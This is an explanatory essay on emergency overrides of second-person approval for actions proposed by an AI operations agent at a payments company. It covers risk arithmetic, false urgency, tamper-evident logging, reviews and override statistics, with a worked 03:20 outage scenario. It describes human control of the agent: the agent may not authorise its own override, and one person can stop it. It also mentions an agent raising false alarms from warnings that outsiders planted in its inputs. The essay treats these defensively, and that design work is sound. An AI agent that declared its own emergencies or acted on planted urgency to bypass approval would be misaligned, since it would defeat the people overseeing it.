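The second condition normally means trying each person on the contact list in turn before overriding. Allowing ten minutes for each of three contacts takes half an hour, so if the harm will happen in ten minutes, the software should call all three at once.

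The nuclear wording is sensible for the third condition. A compliant action rules out the exception only if it is immediately apparent, so an operator doesn't have to search every manual during an emergency. A company can make more alternatives apparent by listing them beside each high-risk action. The list beside "delete queue", for example, could include pausing the queue and moving the service to a standby system.

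The smallest sufficient action might be to delete the ten queue entries that crash a service instead of clearing the whole queue. An override should also cover one exact action, just as an approval does. Some systems instead give the engineer a temporary administrator account, which allows far more than the emergency requires. If a company has to work this way, the account should expire by itself. Under a NIST control, systems automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set period.

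The authoriser should also find out what would limit the damage if the action is wrong. The NRC's enforcement manual calls such measures "compensatory actions" and gives fire-watches as an example. For a deletion, the best measure is a copy of the queue. If staff have time to make one that they can restore, the deletion can be reversed.

The agent must not decide whether an override is justified, because its request may result from a mistaken view of the situation. If it has misread the logs, its conclusion that there is an emergency rests on the same error. The override should therefore require a login that the agent can't use.

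The first controller should not decide alone if anyone else on the list of authorisers is available. The authoriser accepts a risk on the company's behalf, which requires authority more than knowledge of the queue. A senior manager can therefore authorise an override without being qualified as a second controller, much as the nuclear rule lets someone more senior decide without a licence. The software should still label the result "override" rather than "approved", because nobody has judged whether the action is correct. If no authoriser answers, the first controller might be allowed to proceed alone, but only with reversible actions.

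### Convenience, deadlines and refusals

The second approval is often inconvenient, which is an accepted drawback of requiring it. The NRC has a procedure, separate from the one for emergencies, for cases where following the rules would be disruptive without making anyone safer, such as by causing an unnecessary shutdown. The plant must ask the regulator for an exception and can't grant one itself. According to the NRC manual, the procedure is not for routine maintenance, and the plant must show that the exception would cause no net increase in risk.

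A deadline doesn't justify an override by itself either. If the agent doesn't finish a clean-up before a 09:00 meeting, someone will be embarrassed. If it doesn't send a payroll file by 05:00, 2,000 people will go without wages, which might be serious enough. But the company has known about the payroll deadline for weeks and should have scheduled a reviewer for that shift. The NRC's non-emergency procedure applies only if the plant could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and the manual says it is not appropriate to plan on asking for leniency "once something breaks".

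The emergency rules are less strict, since neither § 53.740 nor the pilot's rule requires the emergency to be nobody's fault. That seems right, because passengers shouldn't suffer for a pilot's poor planning, nor should the 2,000 employees suffer for their company's. An override can be justified even when the company caused the emergency, but needing one every payday indicates a staffing problem.

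A refusal rules out an override, because it is evidence that something is wrong with the action. Suppose that 5% of the actions an agent proposes in emergencies are harmful, and that the reviewer refuses 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a refused action is harmful is then

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

That is nearly five times the chance before the review. An override after a refusal would release the actions most likely to do damage. It would also make the second controller's decision advisory, since an engineer who disliked it could call the situation an emergency. An engineer with new evidence should send it to the controller who refused. If the situation gets worse, the engineer can propose a smaller action, which needs a separate decision.

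### False urgency

Overrides give people a reason to make a situation look urgent. A fraudster who can't get a payment past the second controller may fake an alarm, or wait for a night when nobody answers. An agent can also raise a false alarm by mistaking one failed test for an outage, or by repeating a warning that an outsider planted in a message it was processing. An engineer who reads that warning at 3 a.m. may believe it.

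The authoriser should confirm the emergency from a source that neither the agent nor the requester controls, such as independent monitoring or a call to an affected customer. They should take phone numbers from the company directory, because a number in the request could belong to a fraudster. They can also ask what will happen in the next ten minutes if nobody acts. In a real outage, someone can usually answer with a fact that the authoriser can check, such as how many payments are failing.

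Checking an override request takes time, but the delay often matters little compared with what is at stake. If delay costs $3,000 a minute, a two-minute check costs $6,000. Suppose one request in 50 is false and granting a false one costs $2 million. A check that catches only half of the false requests would save an average of $20,000 per request. For a restart that could cost at most $20,000, the same check would save only $200 on average, so a glance at the monitoring screen is enough.

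An unreachable reviewer can be a warning sign. If three reviewers who usually answer all fail to respond during an emergency, they may be asleep, but someone may also have interfered with the phones or the approval system. The authoriser should be even more suspicious if the urgent request is for an action that a second controller returned earlier the same night.

### Whether some actions should have no override

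The case against overrides is that they let people bypass the second controller. An attacker who can't deceive two qualified people will try to deceive one authoriser. Without an override, nobody gains by deceiving, threatening or bribing a manager into granting one. It also seems reckless to let an action that could bankrupt the company depend on a judgement someone makes in a few minutes in the middle of the night.

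The case for an override on every action is that nobody can foresee every emergency. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 on 15 July 1982 to publish a proposed rule allowing nuclear reactor operators to depart from their licence when public safety requires it. The NRC presented the change as a clarification, and the final rule followed in 1983. A payments company should be cautious about claiming that it will never need such an exception, since a nuclear regulator found it necessary to put one in writing.

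Staff may also find their own ways to bypass approval if there is no official override. An engineer who believes customers are in danger might borrow a colleague's password or switch off the approval software. The company would then have an unchecked action and no reliable record of it, which is worse than an official override.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. For each action, the company can try to describe a plausible emergency in which that action would prevent serious harm and no reversible action would. This is easy for an agent unlocking a building's exit, which people may need during a fire, but very hard for one deleting the last backup. Changing the list of approvers and switching off the override log also fail this test, and an override that allowed either would let its user disable the controls on the next override.

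Actions that fail the test should have no override, provided the company can survive waiting for a second controller. If the company could be ruined by a long weekend without reviewers, it needs more reviewers. Technical controls must prevent any single account from carrying out the action, because staff under pressure may ignore a written ban. Actions in the prohibited tier stay prohibited in an emergency, since an override only replaces a missing second approval.

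A company can also keep an override but not let the people on shift declare the emergency. Similarly, US nuclear rules in the eCFR let a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency only after a law, order or directive has established that the emergency exists. The payments company could let only the chief executive declare an emergency that allows very large transfers. This adds a delay, so it suits actions that can wait a few hours.

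### One person to stop, two to start

One person should be able to stop the agent, even when starting a risky action requires two. An unnecessary stop usually just delays the work, while a wrong deletion can be permanent. If stopping the agent for ten minutes costs $3,000 and a wrong deletion costs $200,000, a stop is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds 1.5%. Someone would have trouble persuading a colleague to approve a stop over a risk that small.

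Requiring two people to agree on a stop would also make a stop much less likely. If each person independently notices 60% of dangerous situations, at least one of them notices 84%, but both notice only 36%. A two-person rule for stopping would therefore let almost two thirds of dangerous situations continue.

The nuclear regulations have a comparable rule for load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to changing demand. Under § 53.740, a plant may do this only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation. None of them needs the others' agreement to refuse. The Air Force similarly expects each member of a two-person team to stop an incorrect procedure at once.

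Anyone on shift at the payments company should therefore be able to stop the agent, including people who aren't qualified to approve anything. They can explain why afterwards. An automated monitor can have the same power, for the same reason that an AI reviewer may refuse an action but not approve one.

However, stopping can also be unsafe. According to the NRC manual, the two safest conditions for a nuclear plant are shut down and running at power, and moving between them can increase the risk. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving payments can leave them incomplete. The stop button should therefore put the system into a holding state that staff have tested, rather than cut the power mid-task.

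Some actions that look like stops should still need two approvals. Cancelling every outgoing payment, for example, would stop a faulty payment run, but the company couldn't easily undo the cancellations. Resuming work after a stop counts as starting, and at least one person other than the engineer running the agent should agree that the cause of the stop is gone. Otherwise, an engineer acting in bad faith could switch the agent back on.

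One person could misuse the stop button to disrupt the company, but colleagues would notice quickly. The company should then revoke that person's access to the button and leave everyone else's in place.

### The second failure at 03:20

Four minutes after the engineer requests an override, the payment service fails again. The restart at 02:17 kept it running for about an hour. This time every new payment is failing, and the company is losing $3,000 a minute, ten times as much as before. The agent says corrupted entries in a second queue are crashing the service. That queue also holds 31,000 unprocessed payments. The agent proposes to restart the service with both queues paused, and to delete the second queue.

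The deletion needs two approvals. This time the restart does too, because unusual actions move up a tier and the agent has never restarted the service twice in one night. The software calls the standby reviewers for both types of action. A standby engineer answers, and so does the treasury deputy, who slept through the earlier call. Each needs 25 minutes to reach a computer and check the request.

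Waiting for them costs 25 × $3,000 = $75,000. Acting without them gives up the chance that they would catch a mistake. A second review saves q × d × L on average.

The company uses 0.05 for q, the chance of harm, because its usual figure of 1 in 500 comes from quieter nights. It uses 0.6 for d, the catch rate. The second queue has ten times as many payments as the first, so the company multiplies its earlier estimate of the loss by ten, to $2 million. A wrong restart could lengthen the outage and cost $20,000.

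| | Restart | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is harmful (L) | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected preventable loss if q = 0.05 | $600 | $60,000 |
| Expected preventable loss if q = 0.10 | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Cost of waiting 25 minutes | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Even if the restart were certain to be a mistake, a review would save at most 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000, so it can't be worth a wait that costs $75,000.

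An override is justified only for the restart, which can be done before the deletion. The engineer expects the restart to bring back 80% of new payments, since it worked at 02:17 and the second queue will stay paused. The loss would then fall to $600 a minute, so waiting 25 minutes for someone to review the deletion would cost $15,000, compared with $75,000 without the restart. Because the review is worth $60,000, the company should wait for it before deleting anything.

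Deleting the queue would be a worse choice than the restart even if the restart stopped only just over a fifth of the loss. It would also be worse if the agent were wrong about the cause, because the service would still be failing and the payments would be gone.

### Why the estimates are weakest in an emergency

Without the restart, the case for deleting the queue would depend almost entirely on q, the chance of harm. If q is 10% instead of 5%, the expected preventable loss doubles to $120,000, and waiting becomes cheaper. The break-even point is 6.25%, and nobody at the payments company can tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance at 03:22.

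The 5% figure comes from the agent's 20 proposals in past emergencies, one of which was harmful. Using the same interval calculation as for the reviewers' qualifying test, the true rate could be between about 1% and 24%. The expected preventable loss from the deletion then ranges from roughly $11,000 to $283,000, and the $75,000 cost of waiting is well inside that range.

More data would be of limited help because emergencies differ. The agent is working in conditions it has rarely met, and the fault that caused the outage may also have corrupted the logs it reads. The people estimating the risk are tired and want the outage to end. They probably got some of their information from the agent, so its mistakes can affect both the action it proposes and their estimate of the risk.

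The cost of waiting is uncertain too. If half of the customers whose payments fail try again successfully later, the cost is $37,500, and overriding review of the deletion isn't justified even at q = 0.05. A low catch rate can have the opposite effect. At the company's catch rate of 35% last month, reviewing the deletion would be worth only $35,000. A company with careless reviewers will therefore find overrides easier to justify, and should take that as a reason to improve its reviews.

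Because errors of this size are normal, an override's expected harm should be lower than the cost of waiting even on pessimistic figures. The payments company multiplies the chance of harm by five and halves the cost of waiting, which brings that cost to $37,500. The restart still qualifies, with an expected harm of $3,000, but the deletion doesn't, at $300,000. The factors are a judgement, but the company set them before the emergency, when nobody had a reason to choose convenient ones.

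The head of engineering, who couldn't approve the first deletion, is on the list of people who may authorise overrides. They see on the company's independent monitoring screen that new payments are failing, and confirm that both queues are paused. At 03:26, they authorise one restart and nothing else. It runs at 03:27, and by 03:29 about four in five new payments are going through. The second queue stays where it is until the treasury deputy has checked it.

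## Recording a break-glass override and reviewing it afterwards

No qualified second controller reviewed the 03:27 restart before it ran, so the payments company has to find out afterwards whether restarting was the right decision. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for patient-held medical cards, break-glass access in health care requires a justification, automatic logging and a later review. For an AI agent's action, the company should also alert other people, limit the access and revoke it.

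### From the stated reason to revocation

The authoriser states the reason before access opens, as is often required in hospital systems. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes break-glass functions that require extra authentication and a specific business reason before a restricted patient record opens. At $3,000 a minute, 30 seconds of typing costs the payments company $1,500, so the form should include only fields the software can't fill in. A good reason includes a fact someone can check, such as "all new payments failing since 03:20".

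The software alerts other people as soon as the authoriser confirms the override. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on restricting access to data, recommends an immediate, high-priority alert to the security team. Someone has to acknowledge the alert, because it might otherwise go unread. The software also has to send it by a route that doesn't depend on the failing service.

The override then grants access for one specific action and a short time. *The Data Enclave Advantage* proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary access, so someone who stole the password still couldn't delete anything. It also recommends that several authorised people approve each request. A company that adopts this needs at least two authorisers who can respond at night, or the override will fail for the same reason the original approval did.

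*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, lists common limits on emergency access. Staff must give a reason, re-enter their password, and repeat the procedure for each part of the record, and the access expires. At the hospital trust Hystad studied, ordinary self-granted access lasts a day by default, and staff can extend it themselves. A doctor may well need a record all day, but a restart takes a minute, so the payments company allows five minutes and no extension.

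The software records each step in a log that neither the agent nor anyone involved in the override can alter. The head of engineering can probably edit most of the engineering department's logs, so another department or an outside provider should own this one. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone could still delete the newest entries or rebuild the whole chain, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system. The head of engineering can test the protection by trying to delete a dummy entry.

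The evidence of the emergency needs the same protection. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, represents an emergency request with six fields: the clinician, the patient, the inferred emergency, the permitted scope, the time and a hash of the patient's measurements. The payments company could similarly store a hash of the monitoring data, so that nobody can later substitute a more alarming version undetected.

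The software revokes access once the action has run or the time is up. Someone other than the authoriser then tries the old permission to confirm it no longer works. They also look for temporary changes that are still in place, because staff sometimes switch off a check or widen a role to make an emergency fix work.

### The full record of the restart

The record has two parts, so that a reviewer can tell measurements from one person's judgement. The software writes the first part (the new details are invented):

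| Logged automatically | Entry |
|---|---|
| Override | Number 1, linked to approval request 4473 |
| Requester | Operations agent, with its credential and model version, at 03:21 |
| First controller | On-call engineer, approved at 03:22 |
| Authoriser | Head of engineering, authorised at 03:26 |
| Exact action | One restart of the payment service with both queues paused, with the hash of the command |
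| State at 03:25 | All new payments failing since 03:20, with a saved copy of the monitoring data |
| Attempts to reach reviewers | Three qualified engineers called at 03:22. One answered at 03:23 and needed 25 minutes. Two did not answer. |
| Alerts | Sent to the security desk and the standby engineer at 03:26. The security desk acknowledged at 03:28. |
| Access | One use, expiring at 03:31 |
| Result | Restart ran at 03:27. At 03:29, 81% of new payments were going through. |
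| Revocation | Permission ended at 03:27. The security desk tried it at 03:30, and the system rejected it. |

The head of engineering writes the second part:

| Own account | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason, written at 03:25 | Every new payment has failed since 03:20 |
| Harm feared | About $75,000 in losses before the standby engineer could decide |
| How they confirmed the emergency | Looked at the independent monitoring screen |
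| Alternatives rejected | Waiting 25 minutes (too costly), deleting the second queue (irreversible), moving to the standby system (would take 40 minutes) |
| Known risk | A longer outage, costing up to $20,000 |
| Added at 09:40 | "I didn't ask why the first restart had only lasted an hour." |

The division isn't perfect, because the software logged the call to the standby engineer but the 25 minutes are that engineer's own estimate. Nobody may edit the account once it is in the log, and later additions are timestamped separately. If the account contradicts the log, the reviewer should ask about it before suspecting dishonesty, because tired people misremember times.

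The company should also record requests that nobody granted, such as the engineer's request at 03:16 to delete the duplicates. Several of these in a month could mean that someone keeps exaggerating, or that the company has too few reviewers at night.

### When the log is down, and how long to keep it

The failure that causes an emergency can also take down the log. If the company blocked every override until the log came back, it might fail to prevent avoidable harm, but allowing overrides without a record would give an attacker a reason to disable the log first.

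The software should therefore switch to a second log that runs on separate systems. If that fails too, the authoriser can fill in a paper form, numbered so that a missing one is noticeable, and call someone outside the team, who independently writes down the time, the action and the reason. When the main log is working again, someone copies the entries into it, marks them as copies and keeps the originals. If no record can be made, the company should allow only reversible actions, unless a person is in danger.

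Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed. For the biometric systems that need two people to verify a match, Article 12 requires the logs to identify those people. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules covers all three articles.

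These duties concern automatic logs, so a company could comply and still lose the authoriser's own account. Six months is also short for override records, because a company with two overrides a year would rarely have more than one to look at and couldn't notice a pattern. The payments company, whose agent is probably not a high-risk system, keeps both parts for three years and removes customers' details after the review. The three-year period is a judgement, and financial regulations may require a longer one.

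### Who reviews an override, and what they ask

Nobody who requested, authorised or carried out an override should review it. The people who didn't answer the phone shouldn't either, since the review may criticise them. At the payments company, the head of compliance leads the review, with an engineer from another team to explain the technical evidence.

The standby engineer first checks the restart as soon as they reach a computer, at 03:48, because staff may still be able to undo any damage. The full review takes place within three working days, while people still remember their reasoning. In Norway's health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires organisations to follow up every case of emergency self-access as a nonconformity (a departure from the rules). That is a good default for agent overrides too, because otherwise the company would probably review only the ones that went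 wrong.

The reviewers ask:

- What did the authoriser know at 03:26, and where did the information come from?
- Did the override meet the company's conditions on that information?
- Did the permission allow more than the emergency required?
- Does the log support the authoriser's account?
- Why could no second controller decide in time?
- What would make the same override unnecessary next time?

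There are four possible findings:

| Finding | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | One restart while every payment is failing | Changes the rule if the need is likely to recur |
| Justified but too broad | Four hours of administrator access for the same restart | Checks everything done with the account and narrows the permission |
| Unjustified | Deleting the duplicates at 03:16, with the queue safely paused until 08:00 | Repairs any harm and finds out why the action seemed urgent |
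| Caused by poor staffing | Sending the payroll without review because nobody scheduled a reviewer | Changes the roster and holds the responsible manager to it |

Poor staffing can accompany any of the other findings.

### Judging the decision by what was known

The company estimated a 5% chance that the restart would do harm. If it makes 20 decisions with that risk, there is a 64% chance that at least one does harm, even if all 20 are right on the evidence. Punishing whoever made that decision would be punishing them for bad luck. Conversely, deleting the 2,788 duplicates at 03:16 would have been unjustified, even though it would probably have harmed nobody.

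People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know. The head of compliance could therefore give the reviewing engineer only the evidence from before 03:26, ask for a finding, and reveal the outcome afterwards. In a small company, where everyone has already heard what happened, an outsider would have to do the review. The outcome still matters for compensating customers and for estimating how often the agent's emergency proposals are harmful.

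The reviewers find that the restart was justified. They decide against recommending a night-shift engineer as second controller, because even an engineer already at their desk would have needed about five minutes. That delay would have cost $15,000, and a review of the restart was worth at most $12,000. They instead recommend a narrow rule change that lets the on-call engineer approve a second restart in the same night without a second controller if all new payments are failing and both queues are paused. A third restart would still need a second controller. The reviewers do blame staffing for the earlier problem, when three contacts in a row did not respond to the deletion request.

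### Sanctions and honest reporting

Logging can discourage people from using access they need. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys of health staff. In one, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would trace it to them. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of logging had stopped them reading something they needed for their work. Staff in Hystad's own study said granting themselves access made them feel mistrusted and as if they were doing something illegal.

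An engineer who expects punishment for any override that reviewers later reject might let an outage continue, or bypass the approval and not report it. But a promise never to punish anyone would protect people who invent emergencies. The company should therefore discipline someone who gives a false reason, hides an action or tampers with the record, but respond to an honest misjudgement with training. If the same person keeps misjudging emergencies, the company can take them off the list of authorisers. This may well feel like a punishment to them, but it protects customers and lets them keep their job.

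Reviewers will sometimes struggle to tell exaggeration from honest alarm. It helps if the authoriser wrote down a checkable reason before access opened, when they didn't yet know what they would have to explain.

### When exceptions become routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose staff could grant themselves access to patient records. Staff did this so often and so widely that it was no longer exceptional. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a fixed list.

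Hystad cites a later study by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff granted themselves access 54,096 times in one month (17% of all record views) but used the separate emergency function only 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* summarises another Norwegian study, in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves and together opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

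Hystad's own data from one hospital trust, for August and September 2013, contain 33,577 exceptions, of which 180 were emergencies. Four reasons, all predictable office tasks, account for 77% of the exceptions: quality control, enquiries from the patient's clinician, follow-up work, and requests for documents from authorities, lawyers and insurers. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the exceptions would take about 5,600 hours, the full-time work of 17 people for those two months, while reviewing only the emergencies would take 30 hours.

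A company should keep its emergency override separate from exceptions for convenience, so that someone can review every emergency use. It should also turn frequent exceptions into ordinary permissions. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in their log as starting points for such changes. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should fit how care is delivered in practice. A payments company needs more caution when granting permission for deletions than a hospital does when letting a doctor read a record.

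In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) studied a hospital in Porto that restricted genetic reports to a defined group. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and had to give a reason. By the end of 2012, staff outside the group had made 5,608 attempts. They went ahead in 55% of them and gave up in 45%. The warning deterred people, but the log can't show whether those who gave up were curious or needed the report.

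Giving a reason soon became a formality for some staff. One of the three heaviest users chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 accesses. Another said all 131 times that they belonged, or deserved to belong, to the authorised group. The third typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's exam. All three may have had good grounds, but after the first dozen identical reasons, someone should have corrected the list of authorised staff or talked to the person. Across the hospital, nine in ten attempts came from outside the group, which suggests the list was wrong.

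Overriding an automated medicine cabinet is a closer parallel to bypassing second-controller approval, because the nurse takes the medicine before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a scoping review, reports that frequent non-urgent overrides were a problem in many studies. Possible causes include unclear rules about permitted overrides, poor training and queues at the cabinet. Suggested remedies are to write prescriptions in time and to allow overrides only for particular medical indications. The payments company could similarly request planned deletions during the day and list the emergencies that justify each type of override.

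Software can help when the log is too long for people to read. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in a week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). The paper proposes software that looks for an explanation for each access and leaves only the unexplained ones for people to review. In *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (2018), Stark, Gewald and colleagues sorted more than 60,000 transactions into plausible and questionable ones, so that the hospital's data protection officer no longer had to rely on random samples.

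Such software may miss a lot. Hystad describes a Norwegian pilot that analysed 7.3 million record views and gave 150 an especially high score. Managers followed up 29 of those. Yet in surveys, 13.6% to 17.6% of staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. A company with a handful of overrides a month should have a person read each one.

### Cloudflare's break-glass command

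Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine each merge request (a proposed code change) and a coordinating agent can block it. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change regardless of what the AI found. Cloudflare reports that engineers used this command 288 times in 48,095 merge requests (0.6%) between 10 March and 9 April 2026.

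The command overrides an AI reviewer, and a person has to write the comment, so every override includes a human decision. The payments company's restart, by contrast, lacked the second human review it needed. A company therefore can't use the 0.6% figure to estimate how often its staff will bypass a second controller.

Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other in its account, and engineers who distrusted the AI would probably have used the command more. But the rate is also low because engineers seldom need the command, since the AI reviewers lean towards approval and a single warning doesn't block a change. The share of blocked changes that engineers overrode would be more informative. If the AI had blocked 2,000 changes (an invented figure) and all 288 overrides were for those changes, engineers would have overridden about one block in seven.

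The system detects the command before the AI review starts, so a crash during the review doesn't hide the override. However, Cloudflare designed its tracking software never to delay engineers' work. It stops trying to send a message after two seconds and discards waiting messages if more than 50 pile up, so the override count could be slightly low. That is reasonable for usage statistics, but for an irreversible payment deletion, the company should record the override before the deletion runs.

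### Measures and warning signs

The payments company can track its overrides with a few measures. The thresholds are suggestions:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 1,000 requests | A rise that lasts three months | Too few reviewers, or a two-approval tier that is too large |
| Repeats by person | Far more than colleagues on the same shifts | Misuse, or responsibility for an unreliable system |
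| Repeats by hour | Most fall between 02:00 and 05:00 | No reviewer awake |
| Repeats by action | Three for the same action in a quarter | A rule that no longer fits the work |
| Late reviews | More than one in ten miss the three-day deadline | Nobody has time set aside for reviews |
| Time to revocation | A permission still works after the action | A fault in the automatic revocation |

Small override counts are easy to misread. An increase from four overrides one month to eight the next doubles the rate, but 12 overrides that fall at random into two months would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. The rate per 1,000 requests also drops if the agent starts filing more trivial requests, so the company should report the number of overrides beside it. When comparing people, the company should divide each person's overrides by the number of shifts they worked. Otherwise, the engineer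 who works most of the nights will look suspicious.

Overrides are a late sign of overload. AWS recommends monitoring the number of requests waiting for approval, and a company that does this can notice a growing queue before anyone asks for an override.

### Why zero overrides may not be good news

A month without overrides may mean only that nobody needed one. If staff override three requests in 1,000 on average, a company with 640 requests a month will record no overrides in about 15% of months.

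Staff may also be bypassing approval without reporting it. The company can find these cases by listing every high-risk action that ran, including those staff carried out by hand, and picking out any with no matching approval or override record.

An override may not work when it is needed, for example because an authoriser's login has expired or the security desk has a new phone number. A quarterly drill with a harmless action in a test system would reveal such faults, provided that it covers every step from the stated reason to the revocation. The records should mark drills as drills so that they don't count towards the override rate.

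The payments company recorded no overrides in the six months before the restart. The head of compliance compares the lists and finds three deletions with neither an approval nor an override record (these details are invented). An engineer made all three after midnight, using an old administrator account. The engineer explains that the standby reviewer hadn't answered and that nobody had shown them how to request an override. The company closes the account, adds the override procedure to its on-call training and counts the three deletions as unreported overrides.
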